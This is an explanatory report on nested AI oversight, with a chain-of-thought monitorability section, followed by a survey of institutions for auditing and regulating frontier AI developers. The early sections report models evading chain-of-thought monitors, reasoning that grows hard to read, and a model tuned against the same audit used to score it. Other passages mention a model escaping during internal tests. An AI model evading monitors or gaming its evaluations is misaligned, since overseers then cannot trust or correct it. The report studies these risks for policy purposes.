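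In an experiment that comes closer to nested oversight, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best score on an automated audit of the ten failures was 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The weaker model used only about 2,400 training examples.

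This shows that a model can do useful work on its successor, but the capability gap between the two was very small. They score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The early version had also already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on the same audit that was used to measure its success, so the score is little evidence about faults that the audit misses.

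### Can this reach superhuman systems?

Supporters of nested oversight argue that humans never have to supervise a superhuman system directly. They need to check only the first overseer, which is weak enough to understand, and each generation then helps supervise the next. OpenAI's 2023 plan for "superalignment" relied on building a roughly human-level automated researcher to help evaluate more capable models. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan discusses a similar process called bootstrapping. The results from the four games give this view some support, since in three of them overseers gained more from capability than the systems they oversaw.

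The opposing view is that methods such as debate may not work on superhuman systems at all. If each model oversees the next, people can check less for themselves as the chain grows. They might understand why they trusted the first model, but their trust in the fifth would rest on the verdicts of the four before it. A developer that delegates oversight like this could no longer know whether its safety process works. Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't remove the difficulty, because the stronger model can still make mistakes that its weaker supervisor doesn't recognize.

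Much of this disagreement is about whether checking remains easier than deceiving. In the worked example, an overseer had a 400-point advantage over a system of equal ability. If something like that advantage persists among superhuman models, small steps could extend oversight to much more capable systems, although a 33 per cent success rate would still be far too low for anything dangerous. If the advantage disappears, more steps won't help. The games can't settle this, because none of the models in them was superhuman at the tasks that matter.

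Experts' estimates of the chance that powerful AI will escape human control vary widely. According to Engels and colleagues, Yann LeCun considers it negligible, Dario Amodei has put it at about 10 to 20 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton regards loss of control as the default outcome for superintelligence. Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic versions of their oversight games will eventually narrow this range.

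Another objection is that partial success could be harmful. Methods that let weak overseers train stronger systems help companies build more capable products, whether or not they improve safety. A company could use these methods to develop a system that people cannot independently monitor, and success on easier cases might make it more confident in doing so.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

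Many models currently write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A weaker model or a person can sometimes read this reasoning and spot a plan to cheat, even without being able to do the task. Chen and colleagues' monitors benefited from this.

That advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also found that the model could evade its monitors, though mostly in tests that instructed it to. It says Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better still at evading monitoring in some tests, according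 to the OpenAI system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Suppose that losing readable reasoning cut the overseer's advantage in the worked example from 400 points to 200. Even with the ideal number of steps, the chance of success would fall from 33 per cent to about 7 per cent. Nobody knows how many points readable reasoning is worth in practice, but the calculation shows that nested oversight could depend heavily on it.

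A developer's design choices can also affect how readable a model's reasoning is. Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that repeats parts of its internal computation, which can let a model do more of its work without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, warned that others might do so even if OpenAI didn't, and urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable.

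## Why should public and private bodies set and check standards together?

If AI companies agreed to the standard for readable reasoning that Kokotajlo wants, someone would have to write it and check that the companies followed it. The companies or a government could do both jobs, but supporters of joint institutions, in which public authorities and private organisations share the work, think neither side can do them well alone.

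Supporters of joint standards reason that AI companies have the models, the computing power and most of the expertise, but also have a stake in the results. Governments have legal authority and classified knowledge of threats, but they are slow, short of staff and have little access to the models. Because everyone benefits from sound tests, no single company will pay enough for them. A joint institution is supposed to supply what each side lacks. Some of these premises are much better supported than others.

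### What companies know and what they want

There is good evidence that the companies have an advantage in access. Even the outside check after the Hugging Face attack took place only at OpenAI's invitation. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Wills compares the industry with aviation, nuclear power and drug safety, where governments also oversee firms that know more than they do. The companies' advantage in expertise is probably smaller than their advantage in access, because METR and similar organisations have their own experienced testers.

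Companies have an interest in the results of checks, since a bad result can delay a product. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, which introduces a proposal for regulating frontier AI, accepts that companies have relevant knowledge but warns that they have a conflict of interest in setting the terms.

It is hard to say how much companies' interest in good scores distorts the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a company that can influence which questions go into a test. The company has more reason to do so when the score matters more to its reputation or market access, and when the test's designers are easier to sway. It doesn't have to falsify anything to do this. If its AI model rarely helps hackers but often cheats on long tasks, it can argue for a standard that covers only hacking. A joint institution could make the distortion worse by giving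 companies a say in the design and giving the scores official weight.

### What governments know and what they lack

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists several US government resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. The claim is plausible, even though OpenAI has an interest in the subject. Company staff who ask a model how to make a nerve agent may not recognise which detail in its answer would solve a problem that has held back real weapons programmes, but officials with the right clearance might.

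Classified knowledge is much less useful for judging scalable oversight, because officials can't learn from it whether a critic model is fooling its judge. The government's main contribution here is its power to demand a company's records.

Governments are short of staff, access and speed, but they could reduce these shortages. OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers. Wills concedes that governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries, but he thinks the chance to serve the public and make important decisions would attract some good people. A government that hired enough experts and used the law to obtain access would have less need to share control with the companies.

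### Who pays for a good test

A published test of AI systems comes close to what economists call a public good, something people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. Regulators, customers and rival companies can all rely on the results, but whoever designed the test bears the cost.

Esposito and Zhang use α for the share of a test's social value that its producer captures. Society gains from more spending as long as an extra pound brings more than a pound of benefit. The producer stops earlier, when α times the benefit of an extra pound falls to a pound. Suppose spending £I million on a test brings society £20√I million in benefits. The best amount for society is £100 million, but a company that captures a quarter of the benefit would do best to spend only £6.25 million.

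The tests also become less reliable over time. In the same mathematical model, a score equals the AI system's true quality, plus a systematic bias, plus random noise divided by the test's validity, so halving the validity doubles the noise. Validity falls as AI systems master the questions or as the questions appear in their training data. Someone must then pay experts to write harder questions, which cost more as the systems improve.

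This reasoning is sound if α is below one, but Esposito and Zhang assume that it is and don't measure how much companies underspend. Their data come from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation and so benefits from demand for these workers. The premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for people working on the hardest quarter of tasks than for those on the easiest quarter. This is evidence that the right experts are scarce, but it doesn't show that companies spend too little on tests. Even if companies do underspend, a government could simply pay a university to write better tests.

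The argument for joint institutions therefore also depends on the joint body combining the companies' expertise with the government's independence. Supporters mostly assume that it would, but the companies' interests could instead shape the body's decisions, with too few government staff to check them.

### Direct supervision by government

Wills would keep the companies out of the decisions. He proposes a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level, as bank supervisors do now. They would begin by gathering information and sharing good practices among companies. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

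Setting and checking standards together lets a government build expertise before it writes detailed rules, which suits a technology whose worst risks are still speculative. It also covers models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. A supervisor who regularly interviewed OpenAI's staff might have heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, whereas a body that only tested models before release would have had no reason to ask.

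Wills acknowledges that supervisors could use their discretion arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, expand their role over time or become a target for hackers. They could also grow too deferential to the industry, especially when companies can offer them much higher salaries. He doesn't consider these risks reason enough to reject supervision. But they do mean that excluding companies from decisions wouldn't by itself keep a supervisor independent. Officials who can't understand a model without the developer's explanation will depend on that explanation, even if they make the final decision.

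### Leaving it to the industry

One argument for self-regulation is speed. Developers are usually the first to learn of a new kind of failure, and they can change a test within days, while a law can take years. They also have some reason to restrain one another, since an accident at one company could bring strict rules for all. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access even though no regulator had ordered it to.

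However, OpenAI set the limits of that visit, and another company could refuse one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience thinks companies have too many competing incentives for governments to rely on voluntary compliance. A company that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so executives may be unwilling to go first even if they would all prefer slower releases. Self-regulation needs some way to leave companies worse off if they break a promise than if they keep it.

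### The cost to innovation

Others object to any formal role for government, because the costs of regulation are immediate while many of the harms it is meant to prevent are hypothetical. Suppose a new model would bring society £12 billion in benefits a year, and a compulsory evaluation delays its release by a month. If those benefits are lost and not just postponed, the delay costs £1 billion. To be worth the delay, the evaluation would have to reduce the chance of a £100 billion disaster by at least one percentage point. Nobody knows whether current evaluations reduce risk by nearly that much.

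Compliance costs can also protect the largest companies from competition. A £5 million safety department is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of £10 billion, but 10 per cent for one with sales of £50 million. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience leans towards licensing but accepts that critics have reasonably called licensing anti-competitive. Agencies also tend to take on more tasks over time, so a rule that at first covers only catastrophic risks may expand to cover others.

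These are good reasons to apply the rules only to the most capable models and to keep evaluations short. They are weaker reasons to reject any role for government, because that conclusion also depends on an estimate of the risk, and companies have little reason to count harm to strangers. In Wills's first stage, supervisors would mostly gather information, which might help to produce that estimate and would be far less of a burden than delaying every model by a month.

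### What OpenAI wants

OpenAI's proposal, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Large developers would also have to pay for an independent audit every year, and federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

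A company that sells AI models has reasons to like this plan. It would face one set of rules instead of several, its competitors would have to follow them too, and no official could stop a launch. The plan also includes measures the company might prefer to avoid, such as whistleblower protection, enforceable penalties and continued liability for severe harm. OpenAI's commercial interest is therefore a reason to examine the plan's details, two of which look like weaknesses.

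If CAISI missed a legal deadline for its evaluation, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from agency delays. But if six developers submitted models at once and CAISI had staff for only four evaluations, two models could be released without an evaluation. Companies that wanted less scrutiny would then benefit from keeping CAISI understaffed.

The duty to report critical incidents also refers to deployed models, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal tests. A separate part of the plan provides for periodic outside assessments of models that companies use internally, but these could easily miss an attack that lasts a few days.

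### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's eyes

All of these proposals have to deal with regulatory capture, in which a body that sets or checks rules comes to serve the firms it is meant to control. This can happen without bribery, when an agency depends on a company for information or gets used to seeing problems as the company does. American aviation provides a well-documented example.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every American airliner before its manufacturer can sell it. For more than fifty years, the FAA has delegated part of this work to the manufacturers' employees, as regulators in other countries do. These designees know the aircraft, and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. The arrangement seemed to work. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

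Before 2005, designees at a manufacturer dealt directly with a contact at the FAA. Under a system the FAA introduced that year, Boeing chose and managed its own designees, and its managers stood between them and the agency's experts. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an FAA office of about 45 people came to oversee some 1,500 designees, or 33 for each member of staff. Only six of the office's 24 engineers were senior.

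In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept some documents on the safety of MCAS under its own review, but later delegated them to Boeing. MCAS was new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

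Several designees raised safety concerns within Boeing but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the designees who replied reported possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to turning up to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons", in a survey that only a quarter of the agency's safety staff answered.

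Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the main findings don't depend on that report. The Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded that the system did not ensure that Boeing's designees were independent enough. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Yet Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process.

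Congress changed the law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems, the FAA must approve designees individually, and managers who interfere with them risk penalties. The inspector general also made 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted them all, but two are still listed as open. One of these concerns new technology in existing aircraft models, which was the problem with MCAS. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 more recommendations in an audit of Boeing's production, which is separate from design certification. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the FAA's recent efforts there were "not effective".

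AI companies' own safety testers are in much the same position as Boeing's designees, because they know the product best and are paid by the company that makes it. The FAA's task was easier in some ways, because it had decades of technical standards, could refuse a certificate, and could investigate crashes using wreckage and flight recordings. Delegation was meant for designs that were low-risk and well understood, but it failed with MCAS, which was neither. Frontier models are also poorly understood, so an AI regulator that delegated as the FAA did would be relying on company staff under the same conditions.

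### Enron's auditors

Enron, an American energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after hiding the true state of its finances. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had certified its accounts. Like other public companies, Enron chose and paid its own auditor. It disclosed paying Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost a great deal of business if its auditors had upset Enron.

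The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, relied mostly on auditors and other private watchdogs to find fraud. According to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), SEC staff reviewed none of Enron's financial filings after 1997. The private watchdogs did no better. When news of the misconduct broke, all 15 analysts who covered Enron at major Wall Street firms were recommending its shares, and their employers wanted Enron's investment banking business. The credit rating agencies rated Enron a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy.

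The rating agencies' failure suggests that independence is not enough. Senate staff found that the agencies didn't have the analysts' conflict of interest, but they still failed because they asked too few probing questions and didn't take accounting irregularities seriously enough. An independent AI auditor could fail in the same way if it accepted a developer's account of which tests mattered.

Before the scandal, the accounting profession had largely policed itself through committees and boards. Shaun O'Malley, a former chairman of Price Waterhouse, told senators that this system was "extensive, Byzantine, and insufficient", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002). In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

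The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a private nonprofit, but the SEC supervises it and reviews its rules. The board sets standards for audits of public companies, inspects audit firms, and can investigate and punish them. Public companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on voluntary contributions from the firms it inspects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also bars auditors from selling certain consulting services to companies they audit and requires audit partners to rotate at least every five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators*.

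Congress thus responded to a failure of private checking by creating a joint institution in which the public side has final authority. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board now inspects the auditors' work. Auditors still have an incentive to game the inspections. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that it had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and altered some of its past work. The people who leaked the lists included former board employees whom KPMG had hired.

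An AI auditor would have a harder job than Andersen did. Accountants share detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, and they can ask a bank to confirm a company's cash balance. An AI auditor has no such independent record of whether a model tends to deceive people. The market is also much smaller. An audit firm with five frontier developers as clients could lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them, unless a public body assigned the auditors or collected the fees.

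### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of industry oversight that worked. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded INPO.

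INPO sends teams, usually including experienced staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to discuss mistakes, but it prevents the public from judging INPO's work.

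Joseph Rees, in his 1994 study *Hostages of Each Other*, attributed much of INPO's influence to nuclear companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. The companies also share the financial risk, because federal law requires every other reactor operator to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

Peer pressure was not always enough to make nuclear plants improve. INPO, the industry's own inspection body, had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left. INPO's inspectors knew the plant well, but they needed a government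 order to get the owner to act on their criticism.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period. Neither prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

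AI companies could copy INPO's peer inspections fairly easily, since their engineers understand one another's systems better than most officials do. The conditions that made those inspections effective would be harder to reproduce. Most American power companies had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by sharing what they knew, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. AI developers also have no pooled insurance scheme that makes one pay for another's accident. Finally, INPO could rely on a regulator that could close a plant, but OpenAI's plan would give CAISI no comparable power over a model.

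## What forms could a joint institution take?

OpenAI's plan would have CAISI evaluate a model but leave the release decision with the developer. Other designs for a joint institution divide the work differently, varying in who would write the standard, check compliance and pay, how much the checker could see, and who could stop a release.

| Design | Who writes the standard? | Who checks? | Who pays? | What may the checker see? | Who can stop a release? |
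|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Licensed private regulators | The regulator the company chose | The company | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the regulator's powers |
| Opt-in certification | Licensed private bodies | The body the developer chose | The developer (implied) | Depends on the body | Only the developer |
| Graded auditing | Companies, lawmakers and industry bodies | Accredited auditors | Usually the company | More at each level of assurance | The company, unless a law says otherwise |
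| Government security rules | A federal institute | The same institute | Taxpayers (implied) | Security plans, sites and systems | The institute, by suspending operations |
| Allied partnership | The partners (implied) | The partners (implied) | The partners | The whole project | The partners (implied) |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody yet | Outsiders working inside the company | The company or the evaluator's donors | Up to what internal risk staff see | Only the company |

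### Private regulators that compete for clients

In a 2023 paper, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a market in regulation. A government would license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to choose one. That regulator would set the company's requirements, monitor it and penalise violations. Companies could switch, so regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better tools, including AI systems that help with monitoring.

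A company could also switch to the least demanding regulator. Suppose one regulator requires 200 hours of hacking tests before a release and another requires 20. Unless someone can show that the longer tests prevent more harm, the second regulator will attract more clients. The government therefore has to know enough to spot a lax regulator, although its lack of expertise was a reason for using private regulators.

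Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, builds on this idea but makes it voluntary. His scheme works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards. A developer can ask one of them for certification, and that body then audits the developer once a year.
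3. Certification protects the developer from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful injury or loss) when other people cause harm by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if the body revokes it for breaking the standards, or if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission reviews each body periodically and can revoke its licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.

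Ball doesn't want to leave safety standards to the courts. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write them one case at a time, and he worries that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. He compares AI with electricity and telephone networks, whose providers generally aren't liable when customers use them to commit crimes.

Victims would bear some of the cost. Someone who lost their savings to a fraud committed with a certified model could sue the fraudster but not the developer, and fraudsters are hard to find. As one possible limit, Ball suggests weakening or removing the protection when an incident causes more than, say, $500 million in damage.

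The scheme works only if protection from liability is worth more to a developer than certification costs. Suppose a developer faces a 2 per cent chance each year of having to pay £1 billion over misuse of its models, an expected cost of £20 million a year. It would spend £8 million a year to meet a certifier's standards. If stricter standards cost £30 million a year, it would do better to stay out, unless it especially feared a single ruinous judgment. Certifiers therefore can't set standards that cost developers much more than the expected liability.

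That amount is uncertain. Ball thinks developers are almost certainly liable for some harms already, but courts haven't settled which ones. If courts accepted his argument that developers shouldn't be liable for their customers' crimes, developers would have little reason to seek certification.

Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, including when a model escapes during internal testing. Certification would therefore not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

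Ball's main defence against lax certifiers is collective punishment. If the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer certified by that body loses its protection, so developers have a reason to avoid a body known to be lenient. Ball acknowledges that this is a blunt instrument, and the commission may be unwilling to use it. If one body certified four of the five largest developers, revoking its licence over a failure at one would expose all four to lawsuits, and the commission might prefer to overlook the failure.

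### Audits with levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify what a company says about safety and security. They would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

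An audit could mean anything from a short test of a public chatbot to months of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information. They depend less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole.
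- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less for granted.
- **AAL-4** lets auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

Suppose a company says it ran 40 hacking tests and its model failed them all. An auditor at AAL-1 might repeat a few of the tests but assume the list is complete. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the list with internal records and ask staff about missing tests. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to be sure that nobody had kept a second set of records.

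Brundage and colleagues think frontier developers should start with AAL-1, and that those with the most advanced models should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, and they want governments, companies and philanthropists to fund research to make them feasible. So for now, an auditor could do a good audit and still miss a company's deliberate deception.

Like Ball, Brundage and colleagues would examine companies and not just individual models. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, so approval of one version soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues add that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Under their proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of those assumptions stopped being true. Automated monitoring would check for such changes between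 full audits.

The proposal includes safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry, in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit modelled on the accounting board that Congress created after Enron would oversee the auditors, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

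Brundage and colleagues have not solved the problem of companies paying their own auditors, and they call for urgent work on alternatives. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but could also gain from more demand for it. Ball is also an author, though according to the paper, being listed doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

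### A dangerous result a week before launch

Suppose a developer tests a model internally a week before its planned launch, and the model breaks into nine of ten simulated company networks. Its predecessor broke into two. The developer can delay the launch, restrict who may use the model, or go ahead as planned.

Under Ball's opt-in certification, the private body that certifies a developer might not hear about the result that week. The scheme requires only one audit a year and lets each body decide on any further monitoring. A strict body could require developers to report such a result the same day, but a lenient one might learn of it ten months later.

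Even a certifier that learned of the test result immediately could only threaten to revoke the developer's protection from lawsuits. If the developer launched anyway and a customer used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital might sue. Certification would normally defeat the claim, but the hospital could argue that launching after such a test was grossly negligent. A court would rule on that argument months or years after the attack. The developer therefore decides whether to launch knowing that a court or certifier may later find that it gave up its protection.

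If the certifier's standard requires restrictions on any model that breaks into more than five of the ten networks, the developer knows what it has to do. But if the standard covers only biological weapons, the developer could meet every requirement, launch the model and probably keep its protection, unless a court found gross negligence.

Under auditing, the result should trigger a new review. An earlier finding that the developer's safeguards were adequate may have depended on its models being poor at hacking. If so, that finding would lapse. An auditor working at AAL-2 could read the test records, ask the testers how hard they had pushed the model, and check whether its safeguards stopped an attacker. A week might be long enough for those checks, but not to assess the whole company.

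The auditor would report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The company would still decide whether to launch, but its directors would have an outsider's assessment first and couldn't later claim that nobody had warned them. An insurer or government customer might also require a current audit, in which case launching without one would cost the company money.

Neither design guarantees that anyone outside the company will know the result in time. Even the auditor depends on the company to report it, unless the auditor has continuous access to the test records.

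### Security rules with different kinds of enforcement

A government could give the checker power over the company's operations. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, compares this option with three others (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). It covers security (protection against theft, misuse and tampering), which is narrower than safety.

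The strictest form would require an act of Congress and a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Developers of high-risk models would register them, submit security plans and accept inspections. Government testers would also try to break into the developers' systems. The institute could impose increasing penalties and suspend a company's operations, so it could stop the launch in the hacking example if its rules against misuse covered such a result.

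In a milder model, the government uses its power as a customer. Developers that wanted to sell to federal agencies would need an authorisation based on an outside assessor's audit. The requirements would be stricter for more sensitive uses. The government could withdraw the authorisation, but a developer that didn't want federal business could ignore the scheme.

In the industry-led model, a consortium of companies and other interested parties would write the standards, review outside audits and list certified developers in a public register. The consortium could suspend or expel a company that broke the rules. The last model has no common rules, but the government would help willing companies by sharing intelligence, testing their defences and vetting their staff.

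Mitch and colleagues rate the strictest model high for security and likely compliance, but expect it to burden companies most. They rate federal authorisation medium for security, compliance and burden. They rate the industry consortium medium-low for security and compliance, and voluntary cooperation low for both, but expect neither to burden companies much. These ratings are judgments based on interviews, published literature and case studies of seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

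RAND's team doesn't recommend one model for every case. It thinks government-led rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements if the risk is smaller. The team also thinks companies in the industry consortium may follow a standard more sincerely if they helped write it. However, they may also write a weaker standard to encourage others to join.

### Building frontier models together

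In all of these designs, private companies build the models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) goes further and proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies eventually build them together.

He starts with domestic regulation. Developers would have to notify the government before a very large training run, and later might have to show in advance that the run would be acceptably safe. Independent institutes would test the finished model, and regulators could eventually refuse to authorise its release. The developer in the hacking example would then need the regulator's approval to launch on Monday. The government could enforce the system by denying the most advanced AI chips to companies that didn't comply.

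An international agency would then monitor countries' regulations, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes. Only countries with approved regulations could import the best chips. Finally, a US-led public-private partnership would carry out frontier training at highly secure shared facilities. It would begin with a pilot project, attract more investment if that went well, and absorb the remaining projects over time.

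Belfield bases his case for sharing on cost. He notes that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, and its data centre could need as much electricity as the largest nuclear plants produce. Only the richest companies and states could afford this alone. He argues that a joint project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single country.

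However, a partnership would have its own reasons to overlook a bad result. Governments that had spent hundreds of billions on a project would want it to succeed, and they would also be judging whether its models were safe. Absorbing the other projects would leave fewer independent developers with the expertise to question that judgment.

The proposal also assumes that governments can identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, for which Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Ball objects that many such thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but owed much of their ability to a later stage of training. Belfield accepts that his designs would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres less important.

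### Evaluators inside the company

The arrangement that has made the most progress in practice is outside evaluation of frontier companies, which needs no new agency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.

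Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator working in the company's office could find things that the company had left out.

When he published the essay on 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whether or not other companies followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would match it.

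Six days later, Anthropic announced that its first partner would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

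The choice of Accenture raised doubts about its independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If an Accenture team published a damaging finding, it could put Accenture's wider business with Anthropic at risk, as well as the evaluation contract.

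METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. Under terms announced on 15 October, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR may publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

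These terms followed hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open, according to one of Reuters' sources. It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

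Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is starting in the lowest tier by reviewing the discussion of chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

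OpenAI took longer and has so far offered less. In October it dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will be less willing to have the frank conversations that some evaluators rely on.

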